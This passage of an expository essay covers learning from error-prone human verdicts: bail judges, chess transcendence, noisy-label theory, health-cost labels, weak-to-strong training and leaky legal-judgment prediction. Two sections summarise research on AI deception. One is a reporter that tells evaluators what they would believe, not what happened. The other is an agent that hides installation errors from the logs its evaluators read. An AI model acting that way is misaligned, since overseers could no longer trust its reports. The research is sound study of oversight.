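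The bail figures here all come from this 2017 working paper. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published an article of the same title in 2018. The working paper leaves out another 203,338 cases that were reserved for the final version, so the published figures may differ.

Comparing a model with the judges is difficult because we only learn whether defendants come to court if the judges release them. If a model would release someone the judge jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have come to court. The paper calls this the *selective labels* problem.

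Kleinberg and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating only decisions to jail more people:

1. They grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. Within a group, which judge hears a case is close to random, so different judges see similar defendants.
2. They sorted the judges into five equal groups by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth 76.3%.
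3. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. Outcomes are available for all of these people.
4. They jailed more of them on paper, beginning with those whom the predicted judge rated most likely to be jailed, until the release rate matched that of a stricter group.
5. They counted the missed court dates among those still free and compared the total with what the stricter judges had actually achieved.

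For example, the most lenient judges would release 829 out of 1,000 defendants. The predicted judge picks 66 of these to jail, which leaves 763 released. The second group of judges also released 763 out of 1,000 similar defendants, so the two outcomes differ only in which defendants are released.

The table shows how far "crime", the paper's shorthand for failing to appear, fell relative to the most lenient judges.

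| Judges | Extra defendants jailed (percentage points) | Fall in crime under the actual judges | Under the predicted judge | Under the model trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Third | 9.6 | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Fourth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

The predicted judge did better than the real judges at every level. It could match the second group's 9.9% fall in crime by jailing an extra 4.7% of defendants, compared with the group's own 6.6%, and the model trained on outcomes could do so by jailing an extra 2.8%.

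Kleinberg and colleagues say that the predicted judge achieves roughly half the gain of the model trained on outcomes. This is right if we measure the gain by how many fewer people need to be jailed, which puts the share at 43% to 52%. If we hold jailing fixed and measure the fall in crime, the share is lower, at 34% to 48%. The predicted judge's gain comes from consistency, and the rest requires data on what defendants actually did.

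The method depends on the most lenient judges being no better than stricter ones at spotting risky defendants from things the records leave out, such as their manner in court. If they were better, the defendants they released would be unusually safe, and both models would benefit from starting with them. To check this, the researchers trained a model on defendants the lenient judges released and used it to predict failures to appear among those released by stricter judges. The predictions were about right, so the lenient judges don't seem to have been better at spotting risk.

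The predicted judge also had the advantage of learning from many judges at once, which averaged out differences between them as well as each judge's own inconsistency. The researchers therefore built separate models for single judges with at least 5,000 cases each. The models of the seven judges with the most cases all beat the stricter groups of real judges too, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on pooling judges. This is a slightly weaker test than Goldberg's, though, because it compares each model with groups of judges rather than with the one judge it imitates.

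Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges depart from their usual decisions mostly because of noise. In the lens model's terms, *C* is too small to make up for the inconsistency. But judges may instead sometimes depart from their habits for reasons other than the risk of a missed court date. A judge might release a risky defendant who would otherwise lose a job or leave children without a parent. Such a decision wouldn't be random, even though the law doesn't let judges count these things for their own sake. The study can't test this explanation directly because the records don't include employment or family circumstances.

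The paper's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model trained on outcomes makes every decision and releases some people judges had jailed. The model could cut crime by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42% with the same amount of crime. Here the researchers did have to fill in missing outcomes, so they assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. If, in the worst case, everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear, the reductions would shrink to 14.4% for crime and 18.5% for the number in jail.

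Noise in past decisions can also help a system that learns from outcomes. Inconsistent judges sometimes release the kind of person they usually jail, and the record then shows how such people behave after release. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* models this kind of learning and tests it in hiring. It concludes that an algorithm can reduce human bias if past decisions are noisy enough, but can remove it entirely only under extreme conditions.

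### Why the likeliest answer can beat every expert

Language models learn by imitating the writing of many people, so the same question arises for them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as a model outperforming every expert who produced its training data.

A model that only imitates experts can't outperform the best of them. Suppose five experts are equally likely to answer any given question. A model that imitates the mixture perfectly answers each question like an expert drawn at random, so its average score is the average of the five experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

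Language models have a setting called *temperature* that controls how much their answers vary. At a temperature of 1, a model gives each answer as often as it predicts that answer would appear in the training data. As the temperature approaches 0, it gives the most likely answer every time. Since that answer is the one the largest number of experts would give, a low temperature has the same effect as taking a vote among them.

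A chess player might find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise pick one of four bad moves at random, so that each bad move turns up 10% of the time. A perfect imitator would also play the best move 60% of the time, but a model that always picks the player's most likely move would play the best move every time. Zhang and colleagues call this *denoising*, and it works even with a single expert.

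Choosing the likeliest answer also works when each expert knows only one subject. Suppose ten experts answer a question with ten options, and one knows the answer while the other nine guess at random. On average, each wrong answer gets 9% of the responses and the right one gets 19%, so the likeliest answer is correct.

These examples depend on different people making different mistakes. When errors are correlated, so that people tend to make the same one, taking a vote can make a common mistake more common. Suppose that in some position the obvious move is a blunder and 60% of players play it. A model that plays each move as often as they do will avoid the blunder 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most common move will play it every time.

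Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training models on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300 and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. Each game was a string of text, with no board, no rules and no information about which players were better. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

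At a temperature close to 0, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player they had learned from. At a temperature of 1, they had no such advantage. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly play sensibly but occasionally make blunders that others wouldn't.

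The third model did not exceed 1500. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 plays much like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than random mistakes. In support, they found that stronger players' moves varied less in the positions that came up often enough to compare. Similarly, averaging the judgments of Goldberg's clinicians left little noise to remove. But the researchers proposed the chess explanation after seeing the result, and three models are too few to confirm it.

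The paper also says that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could find. A vote can only choose among moves that somebody would have played.

### Learning from experts who know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate denoising from two other ways a model can outdo its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places and wrote down thousands of facts about it, which gave them complete ground truth. They then created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about others, trained language models on paragraphs the experts "wrote", and tested the models on the true facts.

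In the denoising setting, the experts' errors were independent of each other. When each expert was correct on only 20% of the facts, a model trained on data from 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. With more experts, the errors were spread more thinly and the model did better.

In *skill selection*, experts have different specialities and write more about what they know. A lawyer comments on contracts more often than a chemist does, so most of what a model reads about contracts comes from people who understand them. The model can learn the right answer even if non-experts share a misconception, as long as they seldom write about the subject. In the experiment, models were almost perfectly accurate when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts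 and they mostly kept to their specialities. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model which imitates each in proportion to their share of the data can beat both only if, on average, the better expert on a question also supplies more of the data about it. Records of verdicts don't always have this property. Journal editors try to send papers to reviewers who know the field, but New York's bail courts assign cases almost at random. That made the judges easy to compare, but it also means the records don't contain more decisions from whichever judge is best at a given kind of case.

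*Skill generalisation* is the most demanding of the three because no expert knows the answer. One expert might know who Ana's mother is, and another might know where that woman was born, but neither can say where Ana's mother was born. The researchers trained a larger model on the single facts and on 80,000 combined facts for which one expert knew both halves. It then correctly answered 34% of the questions that required combining two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies.

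Rewording the training paragraphs raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, the mother's name, raised it to over 60%. Each half of the question is then something at least one expert knew, so the task becomes skill selection again. The experts in this last experiment never stated anything false, so the model only had to combine their knowledge, not correct it.

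## When does copying verdicts copy the errors?

A program that gives the most likely verdict in each case avoids an evaluator's occasional mistakes but repeats any mistake the evaluator usually makes. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and we group the cases so that all cases in a group look alike to the program and have the same correct answer. The program gives the evaluator's most common verdict to every case in a group, so it is always right if the evaluator errs less than half the time in that group and always wrong if the evaluator errs more than half the time.

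Suppose an evaluator decides 1,000 cases and errs in 10% of the 800 ordinary ones and 70% of the 200 hard ones. It decides 720 ordinary cases and 60 hard ones correctly, so its accuracy is 78%. An ideal imitator, which always gives the evaluator's most likely verdict for each kind of case, gets every ordinary case right and every hard case wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. It agrees with the evaluator on the 720 ordinary cases the evaluator got right and the 140 hard cases the evaluator got wrong, which is 86% of the total. A perfect decider would agree with the evaluator on only 78% of cases, so a ranking by agreement would put the imitator above the perfect decider.

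| | Accuracy if the evaluator errs in 70% of hard cases | Agreement | Accuracy if the evaluator errs in 40% of hard cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 78% | – | 84% | – |
| Ideal imitator | 80% | 86% | 100% | 84% |
| Perfect decider | 100% | 78% | 100% | 84% |

The imitator is slightly more accurate than the evaluator overall, but it changes who bears the errors. Someone with a hard case has a 30% chance of a correct verdict from the evaluator and no chance of one from the imitator.

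If the evaluator's error rate in hard cases falls from 70% to 40%, the imitator decides every case correctly, although its agreement with the evaluator drops from 86% to 84%. The imitator improves only when the error rate falls below 50%, so a drop from 70% to 51% would not help it.

More verdicts from the same evaluator don't help either. If 70% of the verdicts on some kind of case are "pass", the correct answer may be "pass" and the evaluator wrong 30% of the time, or it may be "fail" and the evaluator wrong 70% of the time. No number of verdicts can distinguish the two. More data can even make a program less accurate. In the example, a program that follows the majority of three past verdicts on each kind of case would be right about 82% of the time, because in some hard cases it would happen to see at least two correct verdicts. With unlimited data, its accuracy would drop to 80%.

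The result also depends on what the files record. Suppose the 200 hard cases are the ones the evaluator hears late in the day, and the files don't include the time. The program then can't separate them from the rest. Every kind of case it can distinguish has an error rate of 22%, so its answers are all correct. If the files do include the time, the program learns the late-day errors and its accuracy falls to 80%.

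The rule fails when cases with different correct answers are identical in the information the program receives. Suppose 100 people submit identical applications for a benefit and 60 of them qualify. The evaluator interviews everyone, correctly rejects the 40 who don't qualify, and approves 36 of the 60 who do, making 24 errors. Since 64 of the 100 verdicts are rejections, a program that predicts the verdict from the forms alone rejects everyone and makes 60 errors.

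### What a record of noisy labels can teach

Machine-learning researchers study this problem as learning from *noisy labels*. They use "noise" for any error in the training labels, including systematic error.

Let *η* be the probability that the correct answer is yes for cases that look a certain way, and let *f* be the evaluator's error rate on them. Assume for now that *f* is the same whether the correct answer is yes or no. A yes verdict is either a correct yes or a mistaken no, so its probability is

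*η*′ = (1 − *f*)*η* + *f*(1 − *η*)

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

*η*′ − ½ = (1 − 2*f*)(*η* − ½)

If *f* is below one half, the factor 1 − 2*f* is positive, so *η*′ and *η* lie on the same side of one half. The more likely verdict is therefore also the answer more likely to be correct. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that a method that learns to predict such verdicts as well as possible also learns to answer correctly as well as possible. The error rate may vary from case to case, as long as it is below one half in every case. The example of applications for a benefit violates the other assumption, because that evaluator errs only when the correct answer is yes.

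Menon and colleagues also limit how much accuracy a program can lose by learning the evaluator's verdicts imperfectly. If its agreement with the evaluator falls short of the best possible, its accuracy can fall short by up to 1/(1 − 2*f*) times as much, where *f* is now the evaluator's highest error rate on any case. With the 40% error rate in the example, the factor is 5. A program that agrees with the evaluator 83% of the time, one point below the best possible 84%, could be up to 5 points below the best possible accuracy.

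Their guarantee covers only plain accuracy, which counts every error equally. Suppose a court wants a program to recommend conviction only if guilt is at least 90% likely, but the past verdicts it learns from were wrong 20% of the time. The program would predict an 80% chance of conviction even for people who are certainly guilty, so it would never recommend conviction. To correct the threshold, the court would need to know the error rate.

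*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) considers cases where the most likely verdict differs from the most likely correct answer. If these make up a share *ε* of all cases, then for yes-or-no questions no method that learns only from the verdicts can guarantee to come closer than *ε*/2 to the best possible accuracy, even with unlimited data. In the example *ε* is 20%, so the unavoidable loss in the worst case is 10 percentage points. Someone who knew which cases were affected, but not which way the evaluator erred, could do no better than toss a coin on them. Training on the verdicts as if they were all correct loses at most 20 points in the long run. Zhu and colleagues recommend this simple approach because more elaborate methods can't guarantee much better accuracy.

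Someone who knew that the evaluator usually errs in the 200 hard cases could reverse the program's answers there and be right every time, but they would have to learn this from outside the record. Im and Grigas (2023) reach the same conclusion in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* for errors that depend on both the case and its correct answer. A developer needs either some labels known to be correct or strong assumptions about where the errors fall.

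### Changing the label

Sometimes the records already contain a better label. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses. The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its makers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost results from many decisions by doctors, insurers and patients rather than one evaluator's verdict, but like a verdict, it can differ systematically from health needs.

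The program predicted costs well, and about equally well for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Black patients at the score that triggered automatic enrolment had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

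The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients, with the same method and the same inputs, and changed only the label.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% by predicted risk | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
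| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models look reasonable by the usual measures of prediction, but the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first to the last. The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of health, since it counts only those a doctor has diagnosed. But measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

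Doctors who saw the scores before enrolling patients corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from drawing patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with one that combined cost and health, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

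### A truthful reporter and a simulated human

Health systems could change the label because someone had recorded the patients' illnesses. A better label is harder to find when the evaluators can't tell what happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault where an AI system protects a diamond from thieves. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the forecast video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe.

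Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still appear to show the diamond. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the swap or the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore want to train another part, the *reporter*, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

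The obvious training data are simple scenarios in which people can be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would fit these data:

- The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into words.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers where people are right, so the training data can't distinguish between them. If a person mislabels even one scenario, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces the mistake. The two give different answers on complicated plans where people would believe a misleading video, and the human simulator's answer is that the diamond is safe.

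This problem goes further than the majority-error rule, because it can arise without the wrong verdicts that the imitator learned from in the 1,000-case example. In the vault example, the reporter may learn to predict the evaluator's beliefs instead of the facts even when every training label is correct.

Christiano and colleagues consider a series of ways to favour the direct translator and look for a counterexample to each. They assume that both the predictor and the human make inferences using a *Bayes net*, a network of variables linked by probabilities.

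| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Let a human operate the vault, try to fool other humans and label the result | The operator knows about tricks the observers miss | The reporter simulates a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a human could think of |
| Use AI assistants to improve the operator's understanding | The labels then cover tricks no unaided human would understand | Training may teach the predictor things that would take far more computing power to explain to people |
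| Search for the world model that best helps humans predict the video | Humans gain whatever understanding the predictor has | The best model may have no variable for "diamond", so humans can't use it to answer the question |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Simulation requires a whole model of human thinking | With a large enough predictor, translation is more complicated still |
| Penalise slow reporters | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a human may be quick by comparison if the predictor is very large |
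| Penalise reporters that need the predictor's late results, such as the finished video | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | Once a robber has secretly rigged the camera, it is settled what people will believe, even before the theft |
| Penalise reporters that work with many different predictors | A translator fits one predictor, while a simulator needs only the video | A simulator can check which predictor it has and answer nonsense if it is the wrong one |
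| Penalise answers that don't fit together across scenarios | A simulator that treats each video separately may contradict itself | A reporter may learn to look consistent by the checks that humans can apply |

A counterexample in this exercise only has to be conceivable, so it shows that a proposal can't guarantee a truthful reporter, not that it would usually fail. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict test because they feared that methods that work on current systems might stop working, with little warning, on much more capable ones. They still thought that penalties on computing time might work if the training questions were difficult enough, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

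### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People already rate AI agents whose work they see only in part. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software and produces a log for a human to judge. If an installation fails, the agent can add code that keeps the error message out of the log. The evaluator then doesn't know whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the program. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough will prefer the clean log to one with an error message, and training on those preferences teaches the agent to hide errors.

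To analyse this, Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators compare logs by estimating how well the agent did, given what they can see. They call the agent's way of behaving its *policy*. Let *J* be how well a policy does on average and *J*ₒ how well it appears to do. Let *E*⁺ be the average amount by which evaluators overestimate it and *E*⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

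*J*ₒ = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

Standard training with unlimited comparisons picks the policy with the highest *J*ₒ. If that policy isn't the best one, and the best one doesn't also have the highest *J*ₒ, then the chosen policy has a higher *J*ₒ but a lower *J* than the best one. Its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must therefore be larger, so its *E*⁺ is higher, its *E*⁻ is lower, or both.

Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more, as when the agent hides errors. They call it *overjustification* when a policy leads the evaluator to underestimate it less but makes the real outcome worse. For instance, an agent whose successful installations leave no trace in the log may produce pages of unwanted detail to show a sceptical evaluator that it did the work. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving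 that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

A developer who knows exactly what evaluators see and how they interpret it can correct for some of this, but not always all of it. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Comparisons between logs can therefore reveal only an average value for the two outcomes, even with unlimited data. If the evaluator strongly objected to switching off error messages, the comparisons would not show it.

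The researchers tested this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the two examples. Standard training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three of the four, but the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the comparisons did not determine which policy was best. They also had to give the program the evaluator's exact beliefs, which nobody would know about a real person.

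### Strong students of weak teachers

Whether a trained model copies its teacher's mistakes in practice is a question for experiments. In 2023 a team at OpenAI used a small model as a stand-in for a fallible human. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples and trained a much larger model on those labels alone. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success was the share of the gap between the two that the student recovered:

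share recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

In one image-recognition test, the weak teacher was right 56.6% of the time, and the strong model trained on correct labels was right 74.9% of the time. The student trained on only the weak teacher's labels scored 64.2%, which closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 41.5%.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of language questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their teachers were very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the weakest teachers but more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which chatbot answer human raters preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%. The "correct" labels here were the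 raters' verdicts, so the 10% measures how much more students agreed with raters, not how much better they identified the better answer.

In many cases, the students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which shows that they had also learned some of the teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15% of the gap, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

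Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by changing the training objective to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student then matched the correct answers more often than it matched the teacher's labels. The method did little or made things worse on some tasks, particularly when student and teacher were close in size.

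### Which mistakes students copy

A weak model normally gives the same answer whenever it sees the same question, so its error rate on any one question is either 0% or 100%. By the majority-error rule, a student with unlimited data and capacity would copy its weak teacher exactly. The students did better than their teachers because they had limited data and could not easily reproduce their teachers' errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

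Burns and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the kind of error while keeping teachers equally accurate. In one experiment, a simple student model answered science questions using a fixed set of features taken from a language model. Teachers that used only some of those features made errors the student could reproduce exactly, and the student was barely more accurate than they were. When the researchers instead changed correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as those teachers' labels, the student was much more accurate than the labels. When they added random errors to the labels of a teacher the student could reproduce, the student was about as accurate as the original teacher, because it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

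They also tested the idea behind the vault's training data, which is to use only cases simple enough for people to label correctly. Models trained on the right answers to easy chess puzzles did well on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than the same models without that training, and sometimes slightly worse.

Later theories try to explain when a student avoids copying its teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews work that attributes the student's improvement over its teacher to teacher errors the student can't fit, and other work in which the improvement grows with the mismatch between the two. It notes that these theories usually don't guarantee that ordinary training will produce the effect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations: the student can represent more than the teacher,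 its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors.

Work on simplified models supports stopping training early. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that too much training makes a strong model overfit to weak labels. In the networks that *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses, the student first learns the simpler components of the teacher's answers, which include the ones it needs. Stopping then keeps it from learning the more complicated components, which contain further mistakes.

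*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) analyzes when a student's error can shrink faster than its teacher's as the amount of data grows. If the teacher's error is mostly variance (roughly, noise that would change with a different training sample), a student with suitable settings can always achieve this. If it is mostly bias (roughly, systematic error that would remain on average), the student can do so only in some cases. If the teacher is already optimally tuned, the student can't. This result is somewhat more hopeful than the majority-error rule, because a student whose limits differ from its teacher's can sometimes correct systematic errors too.

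These results also affect the choice of evaluator. A teacher who is right 85% of the time but makes errors the student can't learn may be more useful than one who is right 90% of the time but makes errors the student learns easily. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves for a simple class of students that the best teacher, and the best way to weight several teachers, depend on which errors the student learns. Choosing the weights from the teachers' errors alone can be arbitrarily worse than the best choice.

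Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may already represent how people think, including their typical mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may therefore imitate human errors much more easily than their student models imitated the errors of small models. The student models had also read many examples of people doing similar tasks well, so the weak labels only had to bring out knowledge the students already had. Future models may not have this advantage on tasks beyond human ability.

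## What have programs that forecast court rulings learned?

A program that matches a court's rulings may have learned how the court decides, including its mistakes. It may instead have found the result in the text that researchers gave it, and learned little about how the court reached it. Most published research on legal outcome prediction can't rule out the second possibility, because the programs read documents that judges wrote after deciding the case.

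### Two early forecasters

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) trained a program to predict whether the court had found a violation. They took 584 published judgments about inhuman treatment, fair trials and private life, half of which found a violation, and removed the part that announces the result. The program's only input was how often certain words and short phrases appeared in the remaining text. They held back a tenth of the cases for testing, trained the program on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on every case. The program was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

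The court's statement of the facts was among the most useful inputs. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the court writes this section and might tailor it to the result. They used it because they had no access to the parties' documents, and they argued that the parties seldom dispute the facts as the court states them. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) were not persuaded. In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, they compared the exercise to "predicting" whether a judge ate cereal for breakfast yesterday from a nutritional analysis of what was on the judge's plate at that meal.

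*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) forecast US Supreme Court rulings from data about the cases and justices, without using the text of judgments. Experts had coded each case in a database by its legal issue, parties, lower court and the political direction of the lower court's ruling. The program also used each justice's identity and voting history. For every term from 1816 to 2015, it trained only on earlier terms, then forecast whether each justice would vote to reverse the lower court. The majority of these forecast votes determined the forecast for the case.

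The program was right in 70.2% of about 28,000 cases. A simple rule that guesses whichever result was more common in the previous ten years was right in 67.5%. The researchers chose the ten-year window after seeing the whole record, which favours the rule, but the program's lead is still small. The program also did worse relative to simple rules in the most recent period, under Chief Justice John Roberts. By then the court was reversing more often. Always guessing "reverse" would have been right in 63% of cases over the last 35 terms, compared with only about 40% over the whole two centuries.

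Most of the inputs were available well before the ruling. One exception is the time between oral argument and decision, which is known only on the day of the ruling. A forecast made months earlier would therefore have been based on slightly less information.

### How a judgment gives away its result

Few later researchers followed the Supreme Court example. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers from the previous ten years that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 of them, about 7%, used information that was available before the ruling. They couldn't tell for another three. Most of the rest used the facts as the final judgment states them, and many reported scores above 90%.

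Suppose a worker says her employer dismissed her for complaining about safety, and the employer says it was for lateness. Before the hearing, the file contains both accounts. The tribunal then decides whom to believe and writes a judgment that includes the facts relevant to the rule it applies. If the tribunal writes that she was late eleven times and ignored two written warnings, a reader can guess who won without knowing any employment law.

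The wording of a ruling sometimes reveals the result, even without the facts of the case. Zambrano (2025) points out in *The Judge Variable* that France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and with "alors que" when it overturns the lower court. Programs given 126,000 of the court's rulings scored 97% or more, and Zambrano suspects they had learned this kind of drafting habit.

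Medvedeva and McBride describe an experiment on the European Court of Human Rights that measured the difference. Researchers trained the same kind of program on the facts in final judgments and on summaries that the court publishes soon after it receives a complaint. They scored it by F1, which is high only if a program finds most of the cases with a given result and is usually right when it forecasts that result. The best program scored 0.92 on the final judgments and 0.64 on the early summaries. Some of that drop may be legitimate, since early summaries leave out evidence that later affects the ruling. The 12 papers with suitable data reported scores between 56% and 79%.

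*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) examined leakage phrase by phrase. The researchers forecast whether each of 33,158 claims from UK Employment Tribunal judgments won, lost or ended some other way. The inputs were a few words describing the claim and a short summary of the facts, which a language model had written from the judgment after being told to leave out the outcome. The best program counted three-word phrases. The researchers had another language model, DeepSeek, pick out 200 of the program's 5,000 phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to".

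They then tested the program with and without those phrases. Scores are F1 averaged over the three outcomes, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones.

| Forecaster | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Program using all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Same program, with the 200 phrases deleted from the test cases | 60.9 |
| Program retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |
| Program using only the 200 phrases | 56.1 |
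| DeepSeek with five worked examples | 54 |
| Legal experts reading the same summaries | about 51 |
| DeepSeek with instructions only | 47 |

The 200 phrases were enough to outscore the experts, but the program did almost as well without them. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments remain usable for prediction if researchers check them for leaks. That may be too generous, because deleting phrases doesn't undo the tribunal's choice of which facts to include. So 61.6 doesn't estimate how well the program would do on documents written before the hearing.

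The list of phrases is also rough. On a sample of 30, DeepSeek's labels matched a law professor's only 53% of the time. One phrase it counted as revealing a win, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages. So some of the 56.1 may come from knowing the type of claim, which a litigant would know from the start.

### Learning who decides

A program with no leaks may still learn things that have little to do with the law. If the file names the judge, for example, it can learn differences between judges that would otherwise be noise. Zambrano recounts an experiment by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling in which a program given only the judges' surnames in European Court of Human Rights cases forecast 65% of the results correctly.

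Zambrano's own study covers 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both. French law lists factors for judges to consider but doesn't rank them, so judges have a lot of discretion. The law also makes profiling named judges a crime, so Zambrano replaced their names with pseudonyms. A language model extracted facts about each family from the judgments. Zambrano then trained one model for each of the 13 judges with the most rulings and a pooled model on 11,975 rulings by other judges.

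The best single-judge model had an F1 of 92.85 and the pooled model's best was 82.63, but they were tested on different cases, and the single-judge score is based on just 63 rulings. When Zambrano rebalanced the training data and reused the same method, the pooled model scored slightly higher on those 63 rulings than the judge's own model, 88.6 to 86.5.

Comparing the two models on the same judge's rulings is fairer. With one of Zambrano's three methods, the judge's own model did better for all 13 judges, by a median of 4.5 points. With each of the other two methods, it did better for 9 of the 13.

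This suggests that judges differ in stable ways, but other explanations are possible. Most of these judges sat in one city, so their models may have learned local conditions. Many cases also involved several children. Zambrano held back a fifth of each judge's rulings for testing and doesn't mention keeping siblings' rulings together. If a judge's model trained on one child's ruling and was then tested on a sibling's, it had an advantage that the pooled model lacked.

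The models relied most on what each parent had asked for and what the child wanted. Without this information, the pooled model's F1 fell from 79 to 61 in one test. Removing everything about abuse, neglect, addiction and fitness as a parent made almost no difference. French law partly explains these results, since judges may rule only on what the parties request. But the results also mean that a program could forecast most rulings well while ignoring facts that should decide some of them.

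Greater predictability need not mean better law, either. Zambrano describes work by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta on asylum rulings, in which a model's F1 score was 89.8 across all judges. When they kept only six judges, three who granted asylum very often and three who rarely or never did, the score rose to 93.8. It rose because these judges were easier to predict, not because the model had become better at asylum law.

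### Good reasoning and correct forecasts

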